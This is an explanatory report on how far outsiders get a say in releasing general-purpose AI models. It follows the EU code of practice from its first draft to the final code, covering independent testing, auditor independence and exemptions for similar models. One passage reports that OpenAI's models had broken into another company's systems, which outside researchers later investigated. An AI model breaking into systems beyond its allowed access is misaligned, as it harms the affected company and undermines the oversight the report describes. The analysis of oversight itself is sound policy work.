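# Matching external input and authorisation to the risk of general-purpose AI

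## External input, authorisation and proportionality explained

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other developers make the most capable ones, and for the most part each developer decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release. Some laws, codes and research proposals would give people outside the company a say in that decision, and a larger say the more dangerous the model is. They differ on who those people should be and how their say should grow with the danger. The options range from requiring the developer to send a government office a letter before the launch to requiring it to get an authority's permission.

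### Models, deployment decisions and risk

A general-purpose AI system is a whole product, such as a chatbot with a search tool, content filters and a subscription page, and the model is the trained network inside it that writes the replies. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm that can stem from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers who sign the code nonetheless recognise that they should also consider the surrounding software and the computing power available when people use the model, because both change the model's effects. The code is voluntary. The *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, written by the experts who led the drafting and available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the code as one way for a provider to comply with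 the Act.

A deployment decision is a developer's decision to release a model, widen access to it, or use it inside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature, notes that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make that choice than about public releases. A rule that applies only from the day of public release does not cover this earlier internal use.

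Risk combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. If one model has a 1% chance a year of causing €10 million of damage and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing €10 billion, the expected loss is €100,000 a year for each. Few people would want the same scrutiny for both, since an insurer can pay out €10 million, but a €10 billion disaster may include deaths that no payment can make up for. Other industries seem to have recognised this problem. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that limits on acceptable risk more commonly use several pairs of severity and likelihood than a single average. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

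AI has no numbers of that quality. Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide whether a model should be released, and advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, meaning levels of skill at dangerous tasks above which extra safeguards apply. So a rule meant to scale with risk usually scales with a stand-in for it, and much depends on how closely that stand-in tracks the risk.

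### A ladder of outside involvement

Outside involvement comes in degrees, and an imaginary model for each degree makes the differences easier to see.

The lowest level of external involvement is notice. For example, a developer makes its summarising model slightly faster and tells a public office the model's name and release date. Nobody outside the developer has examined the model, but the office now knows that it exists and whom to contact.

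The next form of external input is advice. For example, a developer might show a panel of psychologists its launch plan for a new model designed for long, intimate conversations. If the panel recommends a time limit for teenagers, the developer is free to adopt it or to drop it without telling anyone.

In independent testing, an external evaluator, a person or body independent of the developer, tries the model directly instead of relying on the developer's description. For example, an evaluator might run a coding model that finds security flaws in software on a copy of a hospital network and report how far the model gets. Such tests are useful, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that they show what a model can do and do not directly measure the risk it poses. The hospital test would not establish who will get access to the model or whether the safeguards will stop them.

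A review of the whole risk assessment covers those missing parts. For a model that helps untrained people rescue failed virology experiments, reviewers would read the developer's model report, which sets out the risk assessment and the case for release, and check each step of the argument. They would ask whether the developer considered the right threats, whether its tests brought out the model's full skill, and whether the conclusion follows. An audit can be narrower. It checks whether a developer follows a stated standard or its own safety framework, which is its written policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to proceed, so a developer can pass even if that policy is weak.

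A duty to answer objections also places an obligation on the developer. For example, reviewers might object that the monitoring software misses half of what a model does when it works as an autonomous engineer on the developer's own servers. Before giving the model wider permissions, the developer must reply in writing and give reasons wherever it disagrees, but it may still go ahead. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend something similar as a voluntary practice. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and the developer would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations it intends to adopt and how.

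Authorisation is the highest level. Here the imaginary model could guide a small group through making a contagious pathogen if someone removed its safeguards. The developer sends its evidence to an authority and does not release the model until the authority approves, perhaps with conditions.

Authorisation differs from every weaker arrangement because the developer cannot release the model without an outsider's approval. If the outsider runs out of time or money before responding, the model stays unreleased, whereas under the weaker arrangements the developer is free to release it. Advice, testing and review all produce external input, which is outside evidence or advice that informs a deployment decision without settling it. A duty to answer that input makes it harder to ignore. Notice only makes such input possible.

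These placements are debatable. Someone most worried about biological misuse would move the virology model up to authorisation, and an opponent of licensing would put no model at the top level.

### What a rule has to fix

The ladder ranks how much power outsiders have over a release, but not how closely they examine it. An authority could grant permission based on a twenty-page form, while testers with no power over the release could spend a month inside the company. To understand a rule, readers need to know what triggers it, who the outside party is, how independent that party is, how much access and time it gets, and how binding its conclusion is.

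A duty's trigger is the fact that brings it into force. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easy to measure. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train counts as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy and would use it only as a first filter. Capability is a better guide, but it has to be tested, and a developer that does the testing also controls whether outsiders are ever brought in. Other possible triggers are company revenue, a fixed date, a serious incident or a risk tier, which is one of several defined levels of danger used to sort models. A tiered obligation is a duty whose depth or force rises with the tier, while a uniform obligation is the same for everyone in scope.

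The outside party may be a government body, a commercial auditor, a non-profit laboratory or a panel of academics. Its legal form matters less than who picks it, who pays it and who can suppress its findings. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits that were called "external" even though the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and, in some cases, may have been able to veto publication of bad results. The remedies they collect include pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between developers and auditors in either direction. But only a few organisations have the expertise and computing power to examine the most advanced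 models properly, and strict independence rules could disqualify some of them.

On depth, the most useful breakdown comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, who separate access to the model, information about it, and time. Their access levels run as follows:

| Access to the model | Information that goes with it | When it might be suitable |
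|---|---|---|
| Black-box: evaluators ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| Grey-box: evaluators also get limited access to internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| White-box: evaluators get full access, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the results |

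Shallow access tends to produce false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability, so a clean result from a black-box test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Deep access is risky too, because evaluators who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out trade secrets about its architecture, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses requests. Outside evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

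Working in the developer's office does not guarantee assessors deep access either. In the summer of 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved, according to a paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessments should cover the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making, because a model can do harm without being released to the public.

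The force of a conclusion is its effect on the deployment decision. A report may go to a single manager, the board, the public or a government. In the embedded arrangement, serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones would go to a government body if other mechanisms had failed. The evaluators would also keep editorial control of their public reports. The developer could redact sensitive details, but not findings it merely disliked. Publishing these reports would not bind anyone, but it would make the evaluators harder to ignore.

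A government power to order a model off the market doesn't fit neatly on the ladder. Such an order is as binding as a refusal of permission, but the developer may release the model until the government issues one.

### Two meanings of proportionality

Proportionality can mean scaling duties to the level of risk. Article 56 of the AI Act uses the word this way. As quoted by Koessler and colleagues, it requires measures for managing systemic risk to be "proportionate to the risks" and to take account of their severity and probability. The *Safety and Security Chapter* likewise contains a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks". In this sense, proportionality supports heavy duties for a dangerous model as much as light ones for a harmless model.

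In EU law, proportionality also limits public authorities. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union (*Title I Common Provisions*), Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". ACA-Europe's glossary entry *Proportionality* sets out the usual legal test. A court asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, then whether a less restrictive measure was available, and finally whether the benefit exceeds the harm. When drafting laws, lawmakers must take account of the need to minimise burdens and keep them in proportion to the objective, under EUR-Lex's *Protocol (No 2) on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity* (2016).

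A dispute about animal feed shows how the test works. After the crises over mad cow disease and dioxin, a 2002 directive required makers of compound feed to print the percentages of ingredients on the label, within a tolerance of 15% either way, and to give the exact recipe to any customer who asked. Producers challenged both requirements as disproportionate. The judgment, which the case-law database BAILII reproduces, upheld the labelling requirement. If an ingredient turned out to be contaminated, the percentages would help people identify the suspect feed and withdraw it without waiting for laboratory results.

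The Court of Justice struck down the duty to disclose recipes. The duty exposed producers' formulas to copying, possibly by their own customers, and applied whether or not anything was contaminated. The label normally gave enough information already, and public inspectors could demand the documents behind it. The Court ruled this way even though it allows the EU legislature broad discretion in such matters and intervenes only where a measure is manifestly inappropriate. National measures usually face the stricter test of whether a less restrictive means existed, according to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017). *Decision No 623/2007/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) followed from the ruling, which it dates to 6 December 2005.

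The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A law that forced developers to reveal training methods to their customers would be open to the objection that defeated the recipe duty, while confidential access for a regulator or a vetted evaluator looks much easier to defend. To pass the necessity step, an authorisation requirement would have to protect the public better than independent testing and a duty to answer could.

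A licensing rule could therefore match the level of risk and still fail in court if a lighter measure would have achieved the same aim. Drafters have not always separated the two ideas. *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, an account of the EU's November 2024 draft, describes a single proportionality principle that required measures to match the level of risk and also involved tests of suitability and necessity.

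### Risk and the size of the provider

External input and authorisation could also scale with a company's size. However, revenue and headcount indicate what a company can afford, not what its model might do to other people. Size and risk often rise together, because the most advanced models cost a great deal to train and a large company's products reach more users, which can make a failure more severe. But a start-up of thirty people that removes the safeguards from a powerful, freely downloadable model may release something more dangerous than anything a large software company ships that year, and a large company's revenue does not make its spelling corrector hazardous.

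The argument for sparing small firms is that they are less able to bear the cost of outside review. A month of review that a large company would barely notice could ruin a small developer's launch. The legal test can accommodate this concern, since a simpler form, a longer deadline or publicly funded evaluators would all reduce the burden without weakening the protection. It is harder to see how the same argument could excuse a small firm from testing a dangerous model at all, because the risk to people is no lower when the developer is small.

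Developer size has one practical merit as a trigger. Revenue is recorded in the developer's accounts, so nobody has to estimate it, and the developer cannot lower it by testing its model less thoroughly.

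## The European draft code that proposed outside authorisation

The EU's code of practice went through three public drafts in less than four months, and the first, of 14 November 2024, came closest to requiring outside authorisation. It would have had developers state when their decisions to develop or release a model needed permission from someone outside the company, possibly a public authority. Five weeks later the drafters had reduced this to a duty to disclose whether outsiders had any part in those decisions. In December they also narrowed the duty of independent testing, but they widened that duty again in March 2025.

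Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and workshops, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

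The AI Act left the drafters many details to work out. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act relatively vague on how to do this, and listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models concerned. Article 55 does not specify who should carry out the evaluations. When the first draft appeared, The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for the kind of external tests the drafters had in mind. The drafters relied partly on their interpretation of Recital 114, one of the Act's explanatory passages.

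### Authorisation without an authority

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) tied outside scrutiny to risk tiers. Each developer would sort its models' dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies and other sources of risk into tiers of severity (Sub-Measure 9.3). The draft set only one tier, at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards, and each developer would define the rest.

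Several duties became stricter at higher tiers. The developer would write a model report, at this stage called a Safety and Security Report, and under Sub-Measure 13.1 the "level of external input and scrutiny" would be proportional to the tier or to other indicators of risk. Sub-Measure 13.7 would require every report to include the results of a review, and at higher levels of severity the reviewer would have to come from outside the company. Qualified third parties would also validate key test results, especially at high tiers.

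Sub-Measure 14.3 dealt with deployment decisions. A developer would state in its safety framework when its decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors". The draft gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, as an example.

This wording can be read in two ways. The word "when" suggests that some decisions would need an outsider's input or permission and that the developer only had to identify them. But the provision required only a description, so a developer could perhaps have complied by writing "never". Sub-Measure 14.3 also did not mention tiers. Reading it together with 13.1 naturally suggests that only the most dangerous models would need authorisation, but the drafters never said so explicitly.

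The draft would also have involved outsiders before a model's release. Sub-Measure 17.1 called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment of models with systemic risk. The AI Office or third-party evaluators could do this testing. Under Sub-Measure 20.3, developers would send their reports to the AI Office before making the decisions those reports covered, in particular before putting a new model on the market. Sub-Measure 13.8 required these to be the same reports that the company's management used internally.

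For a model in a developer's top tier, an outside reviewer would check the report, independent experts would test the model, and the AI Office would receive the evidence while the developer was still deciding. The developer would then need permission if its framework provided for it.

The draft had no procedure for outside authorisation. It named no body that had to give permission, and it set no deadline for an answer, no grounds for refusal and no route of appeal. A company's own policy also can't oblige a public office to act. If a developer's policy said it would release models in its fourth tier only with the AI Office's approval, and the Office never replied, the developer would have to shelve the model or rewrite the policy. The draft allowed developers to update their policies "as necessary".

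The tiers were an even bigger problem because they determined when outside review of the report began. A developer that set its upper tiers beyond anything it expected to build would never have needed an outside review. Two developers with equally dangerous models could also have faced different levels of scrutiny because they had drawn their tiers differently.

The drafters had started work only in October. They described the draft as light in detail and listed open questions under many of the provisions. They asked what the tiers would be and whether a consensus was already forming. They also asked when independent assessment before deployment was appropriate and when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. They wanted to know how the depth of access, the scope of the tests and the time allowed should vary with the risk, and how to make the measures "relative to severity levels".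 Sub-Measure 14.3 had no open question, although it arguably left the most to settle.

The drafters had a separate principle of proportionality to a provider's size and promised small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply where appropriate. For independent assessment, however, they asked how the AI Office could help these companies obtain one.

The drafters also assumed that these rules would cover only a few models and developers. They wrote that if the numbers grew, a later draft might need more detailed tiers that focused on the models with the largest risks. The later drafts did the opposite, at least for outside scrutiny.

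### A comparison with models already on the market

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December 2024. Under Measure 13.4, developers would describe "if and when" outsiders had input into decisions, particularly where unacceptable risks were involved. The added "if" settled the first draft's ambiguity about whether outside involvement was required, and the drafters also stated this directly: "Fulfilling this commitment does not require such involvement or authorisation". A developer that consulted nobody would comply by disclosing that. The drafters' explanatory note suggested that only developers with such input had something to describe, but the measure also covers developers without it.

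The drafters also stopped tying outside scrutiny of the model report to the model's tier. The report's level of detail still had to match the highest tier the model would reach, but the drafters now only encouraged an outside review that the first draft had required at higher severity.

The work required of the developer itself still depended on the tier. One proposed target was that 80% of the evaluations a developer relied on for its highest tier should be state of the art, compared with 50% for lower tiers.

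To decide when an outside assessor was necessary, Measure 16.1 instead compared the new model with those already on sale. A developer would need an outsider to assess a particular systemic risk in either of two situations:

- It could not provide sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the work required information sensitive to national security.

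Both conditions have a precursor in a preamble in the first draft. The drafters wrote there that detailed assessment mattered most for models likely to pose substantial risk, models with uncertain capabilities and developers without relevant expertise. It mattered less where there was good reason to expect a model to have the same capabilities as models that people had already used safely.

The simplest evidence was similarity to an existing model. The two models' architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and intended use had to match closely enough that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile. A developer that was unsure could ask the AI Office.

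In a hypothetical example, a company already sells a chatbot in the EU that answers chemistry questions, and its successor can also control the robots in an automated laboratory. The company has identified three systemic risks: large-scale manipulation, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. The new ability means the successor does not count as similar to the old chatbot, so the company needs other evidence for each risk.

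The company can assess manipulation risk alone, because the successor behaves just like the old model in every test and the company employs people who know how to run such tests. It needs an outside assessor for biological weapons, because it cannot show that a model able to run a laboratory adds no risk. It also needs one for nuclear risk, because although its tests show no change, interpreting them properly takes classified information that the company does not have.

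The company finds a biosecurity laboratory but no qualified organisation for the nuclear work. After a search in good faith, it may rely on its own nuclear assessment and justify this in the model report. The biosecurity laboratory advises it to leave out the robot controls. The company records its disagreement in the report and launches with the controls. Under Measure 19.4, the report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The drafters encouraged developers to share it two weeks earlier, but this company doesn't. The AI Office therefore learns of the disagreement and the lack of an outside nuclear assessment when customers can already use the model.

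The second draft gave assessors a reasonably strong position on paper. It entitled them to sufficient access, time and resources, protection against retaliation, and the freedom to report their results independently. They had to be sufficiently independent of the developer, with safeguards such as a conflict-of-interest policy. The developer had to take their findings into account and state where it disagreed, which is a mild form of the duty to answer objections.

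The decision to call in outside assessors was weaker, because the developer itself compared its model with those on the market and explained the comparison in a report that might arrive only on launch day. The comparison is also a poor way to match scrutiny to risk. Suppose a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is already on sale. A second model with the same ability would count as adding no risk and need no outside assessor, while a much milder model would need one if it posed a slightly greater risk of some kind than its rivals. Skipping a costly assessment of a near-copy can make sense, since repeating the same tests may teach little, but only if somebody has properly assessed the original and found it safe, which Measure 16.1 did not require.

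### The dispute over pre-approval

The drafters printed their reasons alongside the changes. They had received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft, and their notes describe the respondents by group without naming them. Providers feared that external assessment could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". They also argued that the field of evaluation was too young for strict mandates and that external assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. Other stakeholders continued to insist on sufficient, mandatory external testing before deployment.

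The providers' fear had some basis in the first draft. Under that draft, the AI Office might test models, would receive each model report before the decision, and might give authorisation. A company that has sent its evidence to a regulator and heard nothing may well hesitate to launch, even if no rule forbids it. A testing requirement can also unintentionally delay releases if a model is not allowed to go on sale until one of the few capable evaluators is free.

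A rule can make testing mandatory and still leave the developer free to release the model whatever the result. In their notes on external assessment, the drafters recorded a demand for mandatory tests but not for an outside veto, so the two sides may have been closer than the talk of pre-approval suggests.

The drafters' compromise removed the features that looked most like approval. Developers could reject an assessor's advice and go ahead if they found no assessor. The drafters moved the deadline for the model report because providers worried that submitting it earlier "might suggest requiring approval before deployment". This last change seems to have conceded more than necessary. A short notice period, with an explicit statement that the developer need not wait for an answer, would have left the decision with the company and still let the AI Office notice a missing assessment before launch.

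Respondents also objected to sending the AI Office the same report that the company used internally. They called the requirement onerous and warned that it could damage internal discussion, for example if legal departments began requiring strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters dropped the requirement and instead asked for the reasoning behind the deployment decision. The respondents' concern is plausible, but the change meant that the AI Office could no longer be sure it was reading what the company's decision-makers had read.

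Much of the resistance appears to have been about control over the launch. Few respondents objected to the first draft's provision on independent testing after release, although it also gave outsiders access to the models. But when the second draft described that access as "non-restrictive", stakeholders complained about the wording.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which appeared in the same month as the second draft, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Between 62% and 87% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and at least 91% considered all the measures technically feasible. These results give some support to those who wanted mandatory testing. They do not fully answer the providers' complaint that the evaluation field was immature, because an audit can be technically feasible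 even when too few people are available to carry it out.

### What survived in the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March 2025, after another 336 responses. By then the provisions of the first draft had changed as follows:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' part in the decision (14.3) | Developer states when it needs outside input or authorisation | Developer states whether outsiders have input; it needs none | No commitment makes release depend on outside permission |
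| Scrutiny that grows with the tier (13.1, 13.7) | External input grows with the tier; outside review of the report at higher severity | Detail of the report grows with the tier; outside review encouraged | Depth of analysis varies with the risk; the need for outside assessment does not depend on a tier |
| Independent testing before release (17.1) | "Sufficient" testing of models with systemic risk | Only for risks that meet one of two conditions | All identified systemic risks, unless the model is exempt |
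| Report to the AI Office (20.3) | Before the decision | By the time of release | A report for each model on the market |

The biggest change was to independent testing. From 2 November 2025, outside assessment before release would be the default for every systemic risk that the developer had identified. The draft exempted models at least as safe as another on the market and "safely derived" models, such as compressed versions of a model that had already gone through the code's risk process.

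The drafters had noticed the weakness in the earlier test. In a note on derived models, they warned that too broad a definition of "similar models" would "potentially open a big loop-hole". The model used for comparison therefore had to have gone through the code's risk process, met its developer's criteria for acceptable risk and shown no material safety or security flaws. The developer claiming the exemption also needed to know enough about that model's architecture, safeguards and risk profile. The drafters assumed this knowledge only for fully open-source models and a developer's own models, so relying on a competitor's closed model would have been difficult.

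The one exception was for models that went on the market before 2 May 2025, which could serve as the comparison without having gone through the code's process if they met the other conditions.

The new model also had to score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of relevant capabilities and risks, and have no additional capabilities. Developers usually release a new flagship model because it can do more than the last one, so few flagships would have qualified.

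The chemistry company would have faced stricter requirements under these rules. Control over laboratory robots is an additional capability, so its model loses the entire exemption, and the company needs outside assessors for manipulation as well as for both kinds of weapon. It must use its best efforts to find them, for example through a public call that stays open for at least two weeks. If it still finds no nuclear assessor, it may go ahead, but it must treat the missing assessment as a source of extra risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the nuclear risk is acceptable. The second draft would have required only a written justification for the same gap.

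Developers got some concessions in return. They could turn down an assessor who would not agree to protect confidential information, even if that left them with no assessor. Because stakeholders still considered the evaluation field immature, the drafters delayed the duty until November, six months after they expected to finish the code. When stakeholders complained that the second draft had named the AI Office as a possible assessor, the drafters replied that developers could choose any assessor who met the criteria.

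The drafters removed the second draft's line about contracts that ensure impartiality and policies on conflicts of interest from the list of qualifications for assessors, an omission that deserved more attention than it got in their notes. They still called the assessors "independent", although each developer would choose its own.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not bring back authorisation, and none of its sixteen safety and security commitments made a release depend on an outsider's permission. Under Commitment II.5, the developer would compare its estimate of the risk with acceptance criteria it had defined beforehand and use the result to inform its own decision.

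The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, found the safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft" and criticised the narrower range of risks. But it welcomed the new rules on external assessment, because they made it harder for developers to exclude themselves, and a mechanism for sharing information before deployment, which it wanted the drafters to make more robust. Both judgements look right, because the drafters had given up outside authorisation and scrutiny that rose with the tier, but had made the testing duty much harder to avoid than in December.

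Some technology industry bodies objected to the external risk assessments that the institute liked. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they said that serious issues remained, citing these "burdensome" assessments and the provisions on copyright and transparency. In their notes on external assessment, the drafters no longer listed pre-approval as a concern.

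## Independent evaluation under the final European code

The final code of practice appeared on 10 July 2025, four months after the third draft. It kept that draft's default of outside testing before release, rewrote the exemptions, and left the decision to release with the developer. The European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls the code "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. However, under the code's own objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

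### Who tests what, and when

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states in Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter that signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to the company's own tests.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. A developer first lists the systemic risks its model could pose, which always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then looks for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure. Unless an exemption applies, outsiders must test the model for every risk the developer identifies.

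These tests form part of a full risk assessment, which the developer completes before the model goes on the market. The developer repeats the assessment when something seriously weakens the case for release, such as an accident or access to new tools, and in most cases every six months for its most capable models. While a model is in development or used only inside the company, the developer can rely on lighter checks that need not meet the appendix's standards. Unless those checks prompt a full assessment early, an outside evaluator may first see a model after the developer's engineers have worked with it for months.

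Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. They must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. This glossary definition restored the contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies that the third draft had dropped from its list of qualifications. It is still hard to apply because the code sets no percentage of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent. A small laboratory that earns 40% of its income from one developer's testing contracts might qualify as dependent.

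The chapter's access requirements are fairly demanding. Evaluators get, "as appropriate", the model's internal activity, the probabilities behind its words, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example, not a minimum, of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks short by comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight companies' external testing against these provisions, including Meta and three Chinese developers that do not appear on the Commission's list of signatories.

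The developer must explain in its model report what access it gave evaluators and why it chose them. It must also attach their reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and let the evaluators control publication of their findings. A developer could still choose a lenient evaluator, but it would have to defend the choice to the AI Office.

### The exemption for a similar model

The code does not require outside testing for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable existing model. This exemption resembles substantial equivalence in medical device regulation, and it depends heavily on how similar the two models must be and who confirms that the existing one is safe.

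To claim the exemption, a developer must first show that the older model is a "safe reference model". The model must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into how the model works and its safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

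The developer then compares the two models and must not foresee any materially different way in which the new one could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards may be likely to increase the risk materially. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the developer must allow a wide safety margin.

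Suppose a developer wants to release a coding model that finds and repairs security flaws. On a benchmark of 100 known flaws, it finds 61. The developer's previous model, which went through the full assessment, finds 48. A rival's closed model, which anyone can use through a paid online service, finds 74.

The developer first compares the new model with its own previous one. For manipulation and for chemical and biological harm, the scores are equal, the safeguards are identical and nothing suggests a new route to harm, so the developer is exempt from using an outside evaluator. The exemption fails for cyberattacks because the score rose from 48 to 61, which is well outside the margin of error and plainly relevant to the risk. It also fails for loss of control, because the new model can work unattended for a whole night, whereas a person had to approve each of its predecessor's steps.

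The company might prefer to use the rival's model for the cyber comparison, since 61 is comfortably below 74. Its evidence would look like this:

| What the developer needs to know | Its own previous model | The rival's closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the older model passed a full assessment | It holds the whole file | It may find a published summary, with sensitive details removed |
| How capable the older model is | It can test every version, including one without safeguards | It can run the benchmark only on the version for customers |
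| How the older model works | It knows the architecture and has the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training | It has neither, unless the rival shares them |
| How well the safeguards work | It has the test results and monitoring records | It sees refusals, but not the monitoring or customer checks behind them |

The last row matters most. The rival may verify its customers' identities, watch for attacks in progress and close suspicious accounts within minutes. If the new model goes on sale without such controls, it could be more dangerous with a score of 61 than the rival's model is with a score of 74. The developer cannot determine which model is more dangerous from the benchmark alone, even by running it repeatedly.

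Under Appendix 2.1, the developer automatically has sufficient visibility only if it built the older model or has all the information, including the parameters, that a full assessment would require. A model whose parameters anyone can download may still fall short, because its maker may have kept the training data or test results private. A rival's closed model could qualify if the two companies agreed to share the missing evidence. The code encourages such agreements, but a company has little reason to help a competitor launch sooner.

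The exemption is sensibly more generous than the third draft's in one respect, because a new ability now matters only for the risks it affects. The hypothetical chemistry company that gave its chatbot control of laboratory robots could therefore still assess the risk of manipulation without independent evaluators.

Models from before July 2025 are a weak point, because they can serve as references even if they never went through the code's process. The companies building the most capable systems should benefit less from this concession over time, because their new flagship models are unlikely to score as low as a model from early 2025.

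Repeated small updates could be a bigger problem. Appendix 2 does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside testing can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer might release ten models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, and end up with a considerably more capable model that no outsider has tested. A strict reading would prevent this, since a model that skipped part of the assessment has arguably not completed the "full" process. The AI Office could remove the doubt by requiring that the reference model always be one that outsiders have evaluated.

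If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. It may keep selling the newer model in the meantime, as long as it still considers that model's risks acceptable.

The exemption covers more than testing before release. If a model is similarly safe for a particular risk, the developer need not give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

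### When no evaluator is available

A developer may also go without an outside evaluator if it fails to appoint a qualified one, provided it started searching early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days, roughly double the minimum of two weeks suggested in the third draft. A developer that allows four weeks for the search and four for the tests needs to start about two months before launch.

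If the search fails, the developer must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it judges the risk, and must justify in its model report why the evaluation is missing. The appendix doesn't fix how long a company has to wait for a busy evaluator or how much it must offer to pay. In the example above, the coding company might find that every laboratory able to test for loss of control is booked until spring. It could reasonably postpone its launch, or it could widen its safety margin on paper and go ahead, and in either case it could plausibly argue that it had followed the code.

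Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, must meet the same testing requirement. Samwald and colleagues let them write less detailed model reports and contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". The Office does not have to help, however, and a start-up that asks and gets no help has to rely on the same search as everyone else.

### The developer's own limit

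Outside test results inform a decision whose standard the developer sets in advance. For each of the four risks that are always on the list, the developer defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the developer's current model has reached. In its safety framework, the developer explains which safeguards each tier requires and why meeting its criteria would make the risk acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a cycle in which companies set acceptable levels beforehand and document that they have stayed below them.

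The coding company might set its top cyber tier at completing 70% of a set of simulated attacks without human help. To allow for error, it treats any model that scores above 60% as having reached the tier. Its own staff measure 55%, but an outside laboratory builds better tools around the model and measures 63%.

The company would need its strictest safeguards before release under the laboratory's figure, but not under its own. It must take both results into account, but the code does not require it to accept the higher one. It could argue that real attackers wouldn't have the laboratory's tools. That argument might be sound or merely convenient, and nobody outside the company has the power to decide which before release.

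Under Measure 4.2, the developer may release a model, use it or continue developing it only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and may have to restrict or withdraw it. This is firmer than the third draft, in which the comparison with the developer's criteria only informed the decision. The measure also covers internal use, although outside testing generally comes later.

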